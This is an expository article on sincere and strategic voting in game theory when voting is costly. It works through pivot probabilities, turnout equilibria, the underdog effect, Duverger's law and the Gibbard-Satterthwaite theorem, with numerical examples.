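# Sincere Voting and Equilibrium When Voting Is Costly

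## What it means for a sincere vote to be a best response

Sincere voting means voting for the alternative one prefers. Strategic voting, also called insincere or tactical voting, means voting for a different alternative because one expects a better result from doing so. Economists and political scientists have studied both since the 1950s, largely with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Much of that work concerns whether a voter who votes for what she prefers can also be doing the best she can for herself, given how everyone else behaves and what voting costs her. The cost may be an hour in a queue, a lost shift at work or the trouble of reading up on the candidates. The answer affects how to interpret an election, because the totals are a fair record of what those who turned out want or know if sincere voting is also the best a voter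 can do, but otherwise also reflect voters' guesses about one another.

### Two senses of sincerity

When an election is a contest of tastes or interests, a sincere vote is a vote for the alternative the voter most prefers. In this setting, which economists call private values, each voter knows what she wants, and nothing the others know would change it. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) uses a model of this kind, in which two candidates differ only in ideology, every voter supports one of them, and a number between 0 and 1 measures how much she cares about the difference.

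Jurors, by contrast, all want the verdict that fits the facts, but none of them knows the facts for certain. This setting is called common values, and each voter's private, fallible evidence is called her signal. In *Voluntary Voting* (Krishna and Morgan, 2009), candidate A is the right choice in one of two equally likely states of the world, and candidate B in the other. Every voter gains 1 if the right candidate wins and 0 otherwise, and each sees a signal that points to the right candidate more often than not. Here a sincere vote is a vote for the alternative a voter would choose if she were deciding for everyone using only her own information.

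A sincere voter may vote against her signal. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) calls following the signal informative voting, and one of its examples is a vote on pandemic restrictions. The virus is high-risk with probability 0.4, and a voter receives a "high" signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. After a high signal, the probability that the risk is high is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.36), or about 47 per cent. A sincere voter who wants restrictions only if high risk is more likely than low risk would therefore vote against them despite her signal. Sincere and informative votes coincide when, as Krishna and Morgan assume, the two states are equally likely and signals are correct more than half the time in each. Han and colleagues also allow for electorates that combine voters whose preference depends on the state with voters who would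 keep the same preference whatever the facts.

### Pivotal votes and the decision to turn out

An action is a best response for a voter if no other action has a higher expected payoff for her, given how the others behave. She can vote sincerely, vote for something else, or abstain. A sincere vote is therefore a best response if its expected payoff is at least as high as that of any other vote and that of abstaining.

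Suppose a voter prefers A to B in an election decided by majority rule, with a coin toss to settle ties. A small table can show every possible effect of her vote.

| Votes of the others | She votes for A | She abstains | She votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead by two or more | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| A ahead by one | A wins | A wins | coin toss |
| Level | A wins | coin toss | B wins |
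| A behind by one | coin toss | B wins | B wins |
| A behind by two or more | B wins | B wins | B wins |

Compared with abstaining, a vote for A can affect the outcome only when the other votes are tied or A is one vote behind. If they are tied, the vote turns a coin toss into a certain win for A. If A is one behind, it creates a tie and turns a certain loss into a coin toss. A vote that makes or breaks a tie for first place is pivotal, and the chance of this is the pivot probability. A pivotal vote for A raises A's chance of winning by one half, so it is worth half the difference in the voter's payoff between A winning and B winning.

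The table also shows that, if she votes, she should vote for A. Voting for B is never better for her than voting for A, and in three rows it is worse, so game theorists call voting for B weakly dominated. The cost of voting doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same for both ballots. With two alternatives and private values, sincere voting therefore passes the first test whatever the other voters do. For this reason, *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) lets voters choose only between voting sincerely and abstaining.

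The cost of voting does affect whether a member should turn out. Suppose a member of a three-person club prefers A, and each of the other two votes for A with probability 0.3, votes for B with probability 0.3 and stays home with probability 0.4. Without her vote, A and B are tied with probability 0.34, either because both of the others stay home (0.16) or because they vote for different candidates (0.18). A is one vote behind if one of them votes for B and the other stays home, which has probability 0.24. Her vote is therefore pivotal with probability 0.58, and it changes the winner with half that probability, 0.29. If a victory for A is worth $100 to her, she should vote when voting costs her less than $29. This is her cutoff cost, the highest cost at which she still turns out.

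Krishna and Morgan include the factor of one half in the pivot probability itself, which gives the usual short turnout rule that a person votes if the pivot probability times the benefit exceeds the cost. Some voters also get satisfaction from doing a civic duty. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, subtract that satisfaction from the cost and divide the result by the benefit. The voter then compares this single "effective cost" with the pivot probability.

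In a large electorate the pivot probability is small, and it depends heavily on how close the race is. Meir and Ghalme note that it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes when the expected result is a dead heat, and exponentially when one side has any expected lead. If each of 10,000 votes is equally likely to go either way, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.008, and with a million votes it is still about 0.0008. If each vote instead goes to A with probability 0.51, the chance drops to about 0.001 with 10,000 votes and to around 1 in 10<sup>90</sup> with a million. Anthony Downs raised the puzzle in 1957 of why anyone would vote on such odds when voting is costly, and researchers in the following decades developed turnout models to try to solve it.

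### Equilibrium when voters know different things

The club member above took the habits of the other two as given, but they face the same decision, and their turnout depends on hers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no voter gains by changing only her own. Each voter knows her own preference or signal and her own voting cost, but only the probabilities of everyone else's, so her strategy must specify what she would do for any preference, signal and cost she might have. In this kind of equilibrium, called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each voter's strategy is a best response on average over everything the others might privately know.

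In the club, let each member be equally likely to favour A or B, let a win be worth $100 to her, and let her cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If the others voted 60 per cent of the time, a vote would be worth $29, as before. But then members would vote only when their costs were under $29, which happens 29 per cent of the time, so a turnout of 60 per cent is not an equilibrium. Write *c* for the cutoff cost as a fraction of the benefit, which with these costs is also the probability that a member votes. The other two are level with probability (1 − *c*)² + *c*²/2, and A is one behind with probability *c*(1 − *c*). Half the sum, ½(1 − *c* + *c*²/2), is the value of a vote for A as a fraction of the benefit. A member at the cutoff is indifferent between voting and staying at home, so this value must equal *c*, which gives *c* = 3 − √7, or about 0.354. Members with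 costs below roughly $35 vote for their favourite, the others stay at home, and nobody can gain by doing anything else. Meir and Ghalme state the general condition that a cutoff shared by all voters is an equilibrium exactly when it equals the pivot probability it produces.

Equilibrium on its own is a weak requirement. Suppose that all three members prefer A, that voting is free, and that all three vote for B. No member can change the result alone, so none gains by switching, and the unanimous vote for B is an equilibrium. Lee (2018), in *Representing the Insincere*, a study of committee elections, points out that without voting costs, an equilibrium can support any outcome when there are more than two voters and a standard voting rule. One remedy is to exclude weakly dominated strategies. Another is to introduce a voting cost, even a tiny one. A member whose ballot for B changes nothing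 will then abstain, so the unanimous vote for B is no longer an equilibrium. Costs therefore reduce turnout and also remove some insincere equilibria that free voting permits.

It also matters whether voters can abstain. Theorists use "compulsory voting" to mean that everyone must choose an alternative. Actual laws seldom go that far. Krishna and Morgan observe that they can at best bring people to the polling station, where voters can usually still cast a blank ballot. The strict version fits some committees better, such as university tenure committees that count an abstention as a "no". Under voluntary voting, abstaining saves a cost for citizens who would have to travel to the polls, but not for members already sitting in a meeting. Compulsion removes the test of whether voting is better than abstaining and leaves only the choice between ballots. With private values and two alternatives,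 that choice stays sincere. With common values, people who stay home under voluntary voting may hold different signals from those who vote, and their absence changes what everyone else can infer from a close vote.

### Why models use a Poisson electorate

Many of these models also leave the number of voters to chance. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, proposed drawing it from a Poisson distribution, under which an electorate with an expected size of *n* has exactly *k* members with probability e<sup>−n</sup>n<sup>k</sup>/*k*!. This is somewhat realistic, since no voter knows exactly how many others there are, but its main advantage is simpler arithmetic. If 100 voters are expected, 60 per cent of them favour A and half of each camp turns out, then the votes for A follow a Poisson distribution with mean 30, the votes for B follow one with mean 20, and the two counts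 are independent. In an electorate of exactly 100, the counts would be dependent, because a high count for A would leave fewer people to vote for B. Myerson's other simplifying property, environmental equivalence, is that a voter's beliefs about the number of *other* voters are the same as an outsider's beliefs about the total. Her own membership of the electorate is some evidence that it is large, but she must leave herself out of the count, and these two effects cancel. In general, as Krishna and Morgan show, the probability that she faces *m* others is the probability of *m* + 1 voters in all, times (*m* + 1)/*n*, and with the Poisson formula this equals the probability of *m* voters in all.

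Krishna and Morgan regard the assumption as a convenience that leaves their conclusions unchanged, and *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017) takes the same view of costly voting in large societies. But the assumption can change the results. In *Poisson voting games under proportional rule*, De Sinopoli and Meroni (2021) find a single equilibrium with a Poisson electorate, but a great many in the corresponding model with a known, finite number of voters and complete information. The two models agree in the limit as the electorate grows.

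### Where sincerity can fail

The argument from the table assumed that there are two alternatives, that values are private, and that voters care only about who wins. If any one of these assumptions fails, a voter who has already decided to turn out may do better by voting insincerely.

When there is a third candidate, a sincere vote can be wasted. Myatt (2007) gives the example of the 1970 election for a New York seat in the US Senate, which the Conservative James Buckley won with 38.8 per cent of the vote against 36.8 per cent for Richard Ottinger and 24.3 per cent for Charles Goodell. Myatt counts the votes for Ottinger and Goodell together as the liberal vote, 61 per cent of the total. Buckley led Ottinger by 116,958 votes, so one in twelve of Goodell's supporters could have changed the winner by switching to Ottinger. No single supporter could have done so, but a voter deciding beforehand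 has to consider which tie is more likely. If a tie between Buckley and Ottinger is far more likely than any tie involving Goodell, a Goodell supporter who dislikes Buckley has a reason to vote for Ottinger.

Under common values, a voter can learn something from being pivotal. Her vote matters only if the others are nearly tied, and a near-tie is evidence about the state of the world. In another of the pandemic examples from Han and colleagues, high signals arrive with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. Suppose the two states are equally likely and two other voters follow their signals. They split with probability 0.18 if the risk is high and 0.48 if it is low, so a third voter with a high signal should conclude that low risk is more likely (about 54 per cent) in the only case where her vote counts. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) use this kind of reasoning in *Information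 Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* to show that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium even when everyone wants the same thing.

Votes can also have effects beyond deciding who wins. Under the proportional rule that De Sinopoli and Meroni study, policy is the average of two parties' positions, weighted by their vote shares, so every vote moves policy a little, even without a tie. Suppose the parties are at 0 and 1, and a voter's ideal policy is 0.6, so she prefers the party at 1. If seven others vote for that party and two vote for its rival, her sincere vote brings policy to 0.8. Voting for the party she likes less brings it to 0.7, which is closer to her ideal.

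## 1957 to 1985: two alternatives and a cost of turning out

### The calculus of voting

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Downs modeled citizens as voting when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Political scientists write this rule as PB > C, where P is the chance that one's vote decides the election, B is the benefit of having the preferred candidate win, and C is the cost of voting. Downs was puzzled that millions of people vote although P is close to zero, a problem that became known as the paradox of not voting.

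Riker and Ordeshook responded in 1968 by adding a term, D, to the reward from voting, R = PB − C + D. D covers satisfactions that do not depend on who wins, chiefly that of having done one's duty. A citizen whose D exceeds her C votes even if P is zero. Using University of Michigan election surveys, they compared people with similar levels of felt duty who differed in whether they expected a close race or cared about the result. They concluded that citizens behave as if they made this calculation. According to *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a short retrospective on their article, the original aim was to show that people react logically to how competitive an election is, rather than to introduce the duty term. The retrospective adds that the data on competitiveness were weak and that including D raised the question of whether voting had become rational only by definition.

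Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, raised a related objection. If PB is effectively zero and people vote out of duty, turnout should not vary much between elections, but more Americans vote in presidential years than in off-years, and more vote in contested races than in uncontested ones. Perhaps people feel more duty when a race is contested, though it is hard to see how to test that. Palfrey and Rosenthal were also unpersuaded by Ferejohn and Fiorina's 1974 proposal that voters ignore probabilities and want to avoid the regret of having stayed home when one vote would have mattered. Against this they cited the old one-party South, where presidential turnout was low and people were often more likely to vote in the primary, which was the real contest. They also cited more than 2,000 school-district referendums in Oregon, in which turnout varied strongly with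 the size of the community and so with the chance of being decisive. But small communities differ from large ones in other ways (neighbours notice who stays home), so the Oregon evidence is only suggestive.

### Why a cost rules out the insincere vote

All of this work concerned whether people vote. With two candidates, theorists could assume that anyone who voted would choose the candidate they preferred. For a voter who prefers A, a vote for B is weakly dominated even when voting is free, as the table in the previous section showed. When voting has a positive cost *c*, a vote for B is strictly dominated by abstaining.

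Suppose a voter values a win for A at 1 and a win for B at 0. Let *d* be A's lead over B among everyone else's votes, and let W(*d*) be the chance that A wins with that lead if she stays home. Staying home is then worth W(*d*), and voting for B is worth W(*d* − 1) − *c*, where *c* is the cost of voting. A smaller lead never helps A, so voting for B is worth at least *c* less than staying home at every value of *d*. Voting for B is therefore strictly dominated, so no belief about the other voters could make it a best response, and it can't be part of any equilibrium. The cost of voting affects who votes, but everyone who does vote is sincere.

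The stronger result depends on the cost of voting net of any reward for voting or penalty for abstaining. Riker and Ordeshook's dutiful citizen, whose sense of duty D exceeds her cost of voting C, would rather cast a useless vote than none, so for her an insincere vote is only weakly dominated, as it is when voting is free. In a club of such people who all prefer A, a unanimous vote for B is an equilibrium again. A fine has the same effect. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, put the Australian penalty for failing to vote at $15, so a citizen whose trip to the polls costs her less than that has a negative net cost. To predict that such voters will vote sincerely, a theorist must also assume that they avoid weakly dominated strategies. This assumption is mild, since a voter who violates it gains nothing and risks electing the wrong candidate.

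The proof assumes two alternatives, known preferences, and a voter who cares only about who wins. It also assumes that her vote does not affect *d*, which is reasonable when everyone votes at once. In *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, a randomly chosen group votes first and everyone else sees the count before deciding what to do. Sincerity follows from dominance in the second round, but Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada have to assume it in the first, because an early vote can change later ones.

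### Three citizens

A small example shows both parts of the decision. Three citizens each prefer A or B with equal chance, a win is worth 1 to each of them, and each turns out with probability *p*. This is the three-member club of the previous section, except that everyone now faces the same cost. The gain from a sincere vote, before the cost, is again

½(1 − *p* + *p*²/2).

The gain from voting is ½ if the others never vote and falls to ¼ if they always do. At a cost below ¼ all three vote, and at a cost above ½ none of them does. At a cost of 0.3, full turnout is not an equilibrium because each would rather stay home, and zero turnout is not one because each would rather vote. If all three behave alike, each must vote with a probability *p* that leaves the others indifferent between voting and staying home. Setting the gain equal to 0.3 gives *p* = 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55.

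Suppose one of them prefers A and considers voting for B. The others are as likely to favour one candidate as the other, so her vote helps B exactly as much as a sincere vote would have helped A. It lowers her expected payoff from the result by 0.3, and the trip costs her another 0.3, for a net loss of 0.6. A sincere vote nets zero, the same as staying home. In *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010) derive an equivalent expression for a three-member committee in which the members who stay away are those with no preference.

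### Turnout as a game

Decision theorists before 1980 usually treated P as fixed from outside. But P depends on how many other people vote. It can be tiny if everyone else votes, and it is 1 if nobody else does. Downs had noticed this difficulty, which he called a "maze of conjectural variation", but did not pursue it. Palfrey and Rosenthal thought that this dependence resolved the paradox of not voting, because it is a fallacy to assume that everybody votes and then show that nobody should.

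They credited John Ledyard with seeing this first. In his 1981 model, citizens know their own preferences and the size of the electorate, but only the distribution of everyone else's preferences. Ledyard proved that an equilibrium exists and that turnout in it is positive if some citizens have enough at stake relative to the cost of voting. *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections* (Ledyard 1984) also lets the candidates choose their positions. Both adopt the platform that maximises welfare, and because their platforms are then identical, nobody has a reason to vote.

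Palfrey and Rosenthal held the two alternatives fixed and assumed that everyone knows how many people are on each side and that each has the same cost of voting, *c*. A citizen is then indifferent about voting when 2*c* equals the probability that the others are tied plus the probability that her side is one vote behind. With one person on each side and a cost below ½, both vote and the election is decided by a coin toss, as it would have been if both had stayed home. With two people on one side and no opponents, each would prefer that the other vote. In one equilibrium, each votes with probability 1 − 2*c*. If the cost is 0.3, this probability is 0.4, so neither votes in 36 per cent of elections, and the alternative that nobody supports wins by coin toss in 18 per cent.

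In larger groups, voters compete with the other side and can also free-ride on their own, and there are more equilibria. With three people on each side and a voting cost of about a quarter of the stake, Palfrey and Rosenthal found eleven and suspected there were others. In large electorates, the equilibria they could analyse fall into two kinds. Either almost nobody votes, or turnout is close to twice the minority's share of the electorate, even when the cost of voting is high.

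To see how turnout can be so high, suppose 3,000 citizens favour A, 1,000 favour B, and voting costs 0.1. Exactly 1,000 of the A-supporters vote for certain and the other 2,000 stay home. A B-supporter can then force a tie only if all 999 of her allies vote. She is indifferent between voting and staying home if this happens with probability 0.2, which requires each ally to vote with probability 0.2<sup>1/999</sup>, or 99.84 per cent. About half the electorate votes, and none of these voters would gain by staying home. A higher cost raises turnout in this example, because the chance of being pivotal has to rise to match the cost. At a cost of 0.2, the B-supporters would vote with probability 99.91 per cent.

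This equilibrium is hard to believe as a description of a real election, because a particular thousand A-supporters must know that they are the ones who vote, and everybody must know the exact size of both sides. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, removed the second condition by making voters uncertain about one another's preferences and costs, and this eliminated the high-turnout equilibria. In a large electorate, only people whose net cost of voting is negligible or negative vote. The game-theoretic answer to Downs was therefore close to Riker and Ordeshook's 1968 answer, in which D explains most of the turnout. Later theorists turned to ethical voters and group leaders to explain mass turnout.

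### Larger electorates and the smaller side

The same holds when the three-citizen example is extended to a larger electorate. If the even split and the common cost are kept, and the size of the electorate follows a Poisson distribution, the equilibrium condition determines the expected number of voters. This number does not depend on the size of the electorate unless there are too few citizens to supply it.

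| Cost, as a share of the stake | Expected voters needed | Turnout among 10,000 | Turnout among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.014% | 0.000014% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.16% | 0.00016% |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 16% | 0.016% |
| 0.001 | 159,000 | 100% | 1.6% |

Cutting the cost of voting to a tenth multiplies the number of voters by about a hundred, because the chance of a tie is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. But at any cost the number of voters has a maximum, and once the electorate is larger than that, extra citizens only add to the number who stay home.

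Now suppose that 6,000 citizens are expected to favour A and 4,000 to favour B, and that voting has a cost of 0.01. Supporters of either side gain equally from breaking a tie. They also gain from creating one, which they can do when their side is one vote behind. If both kinds of citizen face the same cost and are indifferent between voting and abstaining, A must be as likely to be one vote behind as B, so the two sides must expect the same number of votes. Each gets about 800, from 13 per cent of the A-supporters and 20 per cent of the B-supporters.

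This is the underdog effect. A member of the larger side has more allies whose votes can stand in for hers, so she free-rides more. Krasa and Polborn let costs vary from person to person and describe behaviour by a cutoff cost for each side. They argue that the smaller side must turn out at a higher rate, because if its candidate had no real chance, nobody on either side would have a reason to vote. Laboratory elections have since shown the same pattern. The pattern can reverse if the larger side also has much lower voting costs. Krasa and Polborn cite Colin Campbell's 1999 result that, when the two sides' costs come from different distributions, the side with the more favourable costs almost certainly wins a large election, whether or not it is the majority.

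Every voter in these models votes sincerely, but the count can still be a misleading measure of what citizens want. In the example, the vote is roughly 800 to 800, although the electorate favours A by three to two.

### Too many voters or too few?

Because each vote affects everyone, the number of people who choose to vote may not be the number that is best for them all. Börgers (2004), in *Costly Voting*, studied the case where each citizen is equally likely to favour either alternative and concluded that turnout is too high. Ghosal and Lockwood (2004), in *Costly Voting and Inefficient Participation*, explain that this happens because each person who votes makes other people's votes less likely to be pivotal, and ignores this loss when deciding whether to vote.

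In the club from the previous section, the three members have voting costs spread evenly between $0 and $100, a win is worth $100, and each member votes if her cost is below about $35. Each ends up with an average of $56.27 after voting costs. Compulsory voting would give each member her preferred result three times in four, worth $75, at an average cost of $50, leaving $25. Tossing a coin instead of voting would give her $50. Voluntary voting beats both, as Börgers found in general. Each member would gain another 43 cents if all three could agree to vote only when their costs were below $28.

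Krasa and Polborn show how much this depends on the even split. Suppose citizens know that A has more supporters. Because the smaller side turns out at a higher rate, the people who stay home favour A even more heavily than the electorate does. If one more A-supporter votes and changes the result, the non-voters as a group gain, and in a large electorate nearly everybody is a non-voter. But the others who voted lose slightly on balance when that vote turns a one-vote defeat into a tie, because B's voters outnumber A's among them by one. The non-voters' gain exceeds this loss unless opinion is almost evenly divided or almost everyone already votes. Turnout in a large electorate is therefore usually too low, and the best subsidy approaches the lowest voting cost anyone has. An earlier working paper on the same model (Krasa and Polborn 2005) showed that some subsidy secures the efficient choice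 with near-negligible voting costs per head.

One of Krasa and Polborn's examples has 20 citizens, whose voting costs are between 1 and 5 per cent of the stake. Everyone votes as long as the expected split is no more lopsided than about 60 to 40. When it is slightly more lopsided, some citizens abstain, and a subsidy that brings them back does slight harm. When it is more lopsided still, the subsidy helps, and the benefit is much larger than that harm. The two conclusions about turnout are therefore consistent, but Krasa and Polborn's assumptions seem more useful for real elections, because an exactly even expected split is a special case.

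Both models give every citizen the same stake. Chakravarty and colleagues point out that free voting counts a mild preference as heavily as a strong one, and that a cost can screen out the mild ones. In their example, a committee of two decides whose district gets a casino. If only one member attends, that member's district wins; otherwise a coin toss decides. Suppose each member values the casino at 1 or 10 with equal chance, and attending costs 0.6. Attending always raises a member's chance of winning by one half, so members with a value of 10 attend and those with a value of 1 do not. Half the time exactly one member has a value of 10, and that member's district gets the casino. Under free voting, both would attend and the coin toss would yield an average value of 5.5 in these cases. The attendance cost therefore raises the expected value of the casino by 2.25, while the two members' expected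 costs total 0.6.

### When the cost or the candidates can change

In *No Midcost Democracy*, Gersbach and colleagues return to a single voting cost that everybody faces and ask where a government should set it. Some citizens are partisans who always vote, and the rest vote only if it is worth the cost. The cost determines which equilibria exist. Suppose there are an expected 10,000 citizens, 60 per cent of whom favour A, and one in ten on each side is a partisan. The partisans alone then cast an expected 600 votes for A and 400 for B. If the cost is above about 1.15 per cent of the stake, nobody else votes and A almost certainly wins. If it is below about 0.45 per cent, A is also ahead in every equilibrium, either because most citizens vote or because A's partisans lead by so much that nobody else votes.

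Between those two figures there is an additional equilibrium in which each side is equally likely to win. At a cost of 0.8 per cent, both sides can expect about 1,240 votes, with 12 per cent of A's non-partisans and 23 per cent of B's turning out. At that cost there is also an equilibrium in which only partisans vote and A wins, and the model does not determine which of the two will occur. Avoiding middling costs therefore avoids a risk, provided that partisans reflect the majority. A reform that made voting somewhat easier could move an electorate from a safe high cost into the range where the minority can win half the time.

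Gersbach and colleagues assume that voters avoid weakly dominated strategies, and derive sincere voting from this. They did not need the assumption for the non-partisans, because voting has a positive cost and abstaining is allowed. The partisans are not players in the game, and their sincere votes are part of the set-up.

*Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) assumes sincere voting throughout. Two candidates choose positions on a line from 0 to 1 to get as many votes as they can. A citizen votes for the nearer one if the difference between her distances to the two candidates is at least as large as her cost of voting. This rule excludes insincere votes and contains no pivot probability, so citizens act as if each of them decided the election. By the dominance argument, those who vote choose the right candidate. But in an electorate too large for one vote to count,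 anyone with a positive cost who cares only about the result would do better to stay home.

When everyone must vote, two such candidates both take the median voter's position. Here they stay apart, because candidates with similar positions give their own supporters too little reason to turn out. If citizens' positions and voting costs are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the candidates settle at ¼ and ¾, and three in eight citizens vote. Wolf and Meir find that the distance between candidates depends on how strongly turnout responds to the stakes, and that low turnout by itself has no effect. They construct cases in which costs are higher and fewer people vote, yet the candidates are closer together.

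Ledyard's candidates also faced voters with private costs, but they converged. His voters take into account that their chance of being decisive changes as the candidates move, which Wolf and Meir leave out. If every citizen instead discounted the stakes by the same fixed chance of being decisive, then with evenly spread costs the candidates would still stand at ¼ and ¾ rather than converge, and fewer people would vote.

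## 1951 to 1997: three or more candidates when everyone votes

A citizen who votes in a two-candidate election has no reason to vote for anyone but the candidate she prefers. With three candidates, she may do better by voting for her second choice. The classic work on when she should do so leaves out the cost of voting and assumes that everybody votes.

### The wasted vote

Maurice Duverger made the best-known argument about wasted votes in *Political Parties* (1951). Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Duverger argued that supporters of a third party soon realise they are wasting their votes and tend to switch to "the less evil of its two adversaries" to keep the greater evil out. Third parties also win a smaller share of seats than of votes. Duverger thought that these two effects push countries with plurality rule towards two-party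 systems, a tendency now known as Duverger's law. The argument about wasted votes was already old, and Palfrey's *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law* (1989) quotes a version by Droop from around 1870.

The wasted-vote argument applies to each contest separately, so the two leading parties can differ from place to place. Palfrey points out that most Canadian provinces have two main parties, but not always the same two. A two-party system also doesn't prove that voters are strategic. *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* argues that candidates' own calculations could produce one without any strategic voting.

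### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Plurality rule is not unusual in giving voters a reason to be insincere. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance does so, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the theorem in its usual form. Suppose that there are at least three alternatives, that voters may rank them in any order, and that the rule picks exactly one winner for every possible set of ballots. Then at least one of the following is true:

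- one fixed voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins;
- some alternative cannot win, whatever the ballots;
- for some set of preferences, at least one voter can get a result she likes better by misreporting hers.

Few people would accept a rule with either of the first two properties, which leaves the third, known as manipulability. Redesigning the ballot does not avoid it, because Gibbard derived the result from a broader theorem about any procedure in which people's actions jointly determine an outcome. Unless such a procedure is trivial, it cannot guarantee every participant an action that is best whatever the others do.

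Manipulation can be avoided under some conditions. With two alternatives, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. With more, the alternatives may lie on a line, such as a range of tax rates, and each voter may prefer the closer of any two options on the same side of her favourite. If the number of voters is also odd, choosing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Honesty is also always best if officials draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, though hardly anyone would want to choose a government that way.

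Conitzer and Walsh illustrate manipulation with a three-voter plurality election in which alphabetical order breaks ties. The first voter votes for *a* and the second for *b*. The third prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If she votes for *c*, the three-way tie goes to *a*, her last choice, but if she votes for *b*, *b* wins.

The theorem shows only that at least one such case exists, not how common such cases are. This small election has 216 possible combinations of rankings, and in 36 of them, or one in six, some voter could gain by misreporting while the others vote sincerely. Such cases are much rarer in a large election, where a single vote seldom changes the result.

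The theorem also does not show whether, in a given election, a sincere vote is a best response for a voter who has to decide before the count. Manipulation is worth trying only if the third voter knows, or at least strongly suspects, what the other two will do. If the second voter ranks *c* above *a*, reasons in the same way and switches to *c*, the three-way tie returns and *a* wins.

### When to desert a favourite

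Take a voter who values a win for A at 1, a win for B at λ and a win for C at 0, with λ between 0 and 1. Let p(AB) be the chance that A and B are level for first place among the other voters, and define p(AC) and p(BC) in the same way. Assume that a candidate is as likely to be one vote behind the leader as level, and ignore three-way ties. A pivotal vote is again worth half the difference between the outcomes, so the two cases together are worth p times that difference. Compared with a blank ballot, her two serious options have these effects:

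| Close race | A vote for A | A vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | gains (1 − λ)·p(AB) | loses (1 − λ)·p(AB) |
| A and C | gains p(AC) | no effect |
| B and C | no effect | gains λ·p(BC) |

A vote for B is therefore better when

λ·p(BC) > 2(1 − λ)·p(AB) + p(AC).

The 2 appears because switching from A to B changes the margin between them by two votes. Suppose that p(BC) is 0.010 and that the other two probabilities are 0.001. If λ is 0.5, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.002, so she should desert A. If λ is 0.1, the left side is 0.001 and the right side is 0.0028, so she should stay with A. The two sides are equal at λ = 0.25.

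Palfrey derives the same condition in slightly different notation. Because λ is less than 1, the condition can hold only if p(BC) is greater than p(AC). A voter should therefore desert her first choice only if her vote is more likely to decide between her second and last choices than between her first and last. Palfrey credits Gary Cox with showing in 1987 that this requires her second choice to be ahead of her first in expected votes. Supporters of the two leading candidates can vote sincerely even if they are as calculating as everyone else.

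Dominance determines how to vote when there are two candidates, but it rules out very little when there are three. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C. Voting for C is weakly dominated, because moving that vote to A can only help A or hurt C. But voting for B is best if B and C are tied and A is far behind, and voting for A is best if A and C are tied, so neither can be ruled out without some belief about the other voters. Arzumanyan and Polborn (2017) add in *Costly voting with multiple candidates under plurality rule* that repeating the elimination, assuming nobody casts a dominated vote, usually doesn't narrow the possible results either.

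### Why large electorates favour two candidates

Palfrey asked what happens when all voters follow the desertion condition and have correct expectations of one another. In this model everyone votes, nobody votes for her last choice, and preferences are private. As the electorate grows, there is no equilibrium in which a third candidate keeps a vote share smaller than both of the others' but above zero.

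In a large electorate, one kind of close race becomes far more likely than any other. Suppose each of the other voters chooses C with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.31 and A with probability 0.29. A is only two percentage points less likely to be chosen than B, but the effect of that gap depends heavily on the number of voters.

| Number of other voters | p(BC) divided by p(AC) | A's supporters desert if λ is above |
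|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1.7 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | about 24 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | about 35 trillion | practically 0 |

With 100 voters, most of A's supporters might reasonably keep voting for A, but with 10,000, those who see even the slightest difference between B and C should switch to whichever they prefer. A then falls further behind, and B's and C's supporters have no reason to switch to A. To prove the result, Palfrey assumes that A keeps a positive share of the vote in the limit. The ratio in the middle column then grows without bound, so A loses every supporter, which contradicts the assumption. The argument extends to any number of candidates, because a close race between the top two becomes far more likely than one between any other pair.

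The calculation assumes that every voter knows the probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. In a real campaign nobody knows them to within two points, and a voter who thought that A might be ahead of B would be slower to switch.

### Self-fulfilling beliefs

Palfrey's theorem leaves only two candidates in the running but does not determine which two. With three candidates and at least four voters, there is an equilibrium for each possible pair. If everyone expects A and C to be the only contenders, B's supporters choose between those two, which confirms the expectation. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs.

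In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) defined a voting equilibrium as a situation in which people vote in their own best interest, given their beliefs about which pairs of candidates might be in a close race, and the resulting vote totals justify those beliefs. They proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists.

In *Approval Voting*, Weber describes the main example, in which candidates A and B appeal to similar voters, who together form a majority, while a large minority supports C.

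| Voters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under plurality rule there are three equilibria. In one, the whole majority votes for A, who wins with 60 per cent. In another, it votes for B, who wins with the same share. In the third, everyone votes sincerely and C wins with 40 per cent. A and B are then tied for second and equally likely to catch C, so an A-supporter who switched would give up a chance of electing A, worth 10 to her, for an equal chance of electing B, worth 9. She and everyone else in her position therefore keep voting sincerely, even though the majority gets its worst result.

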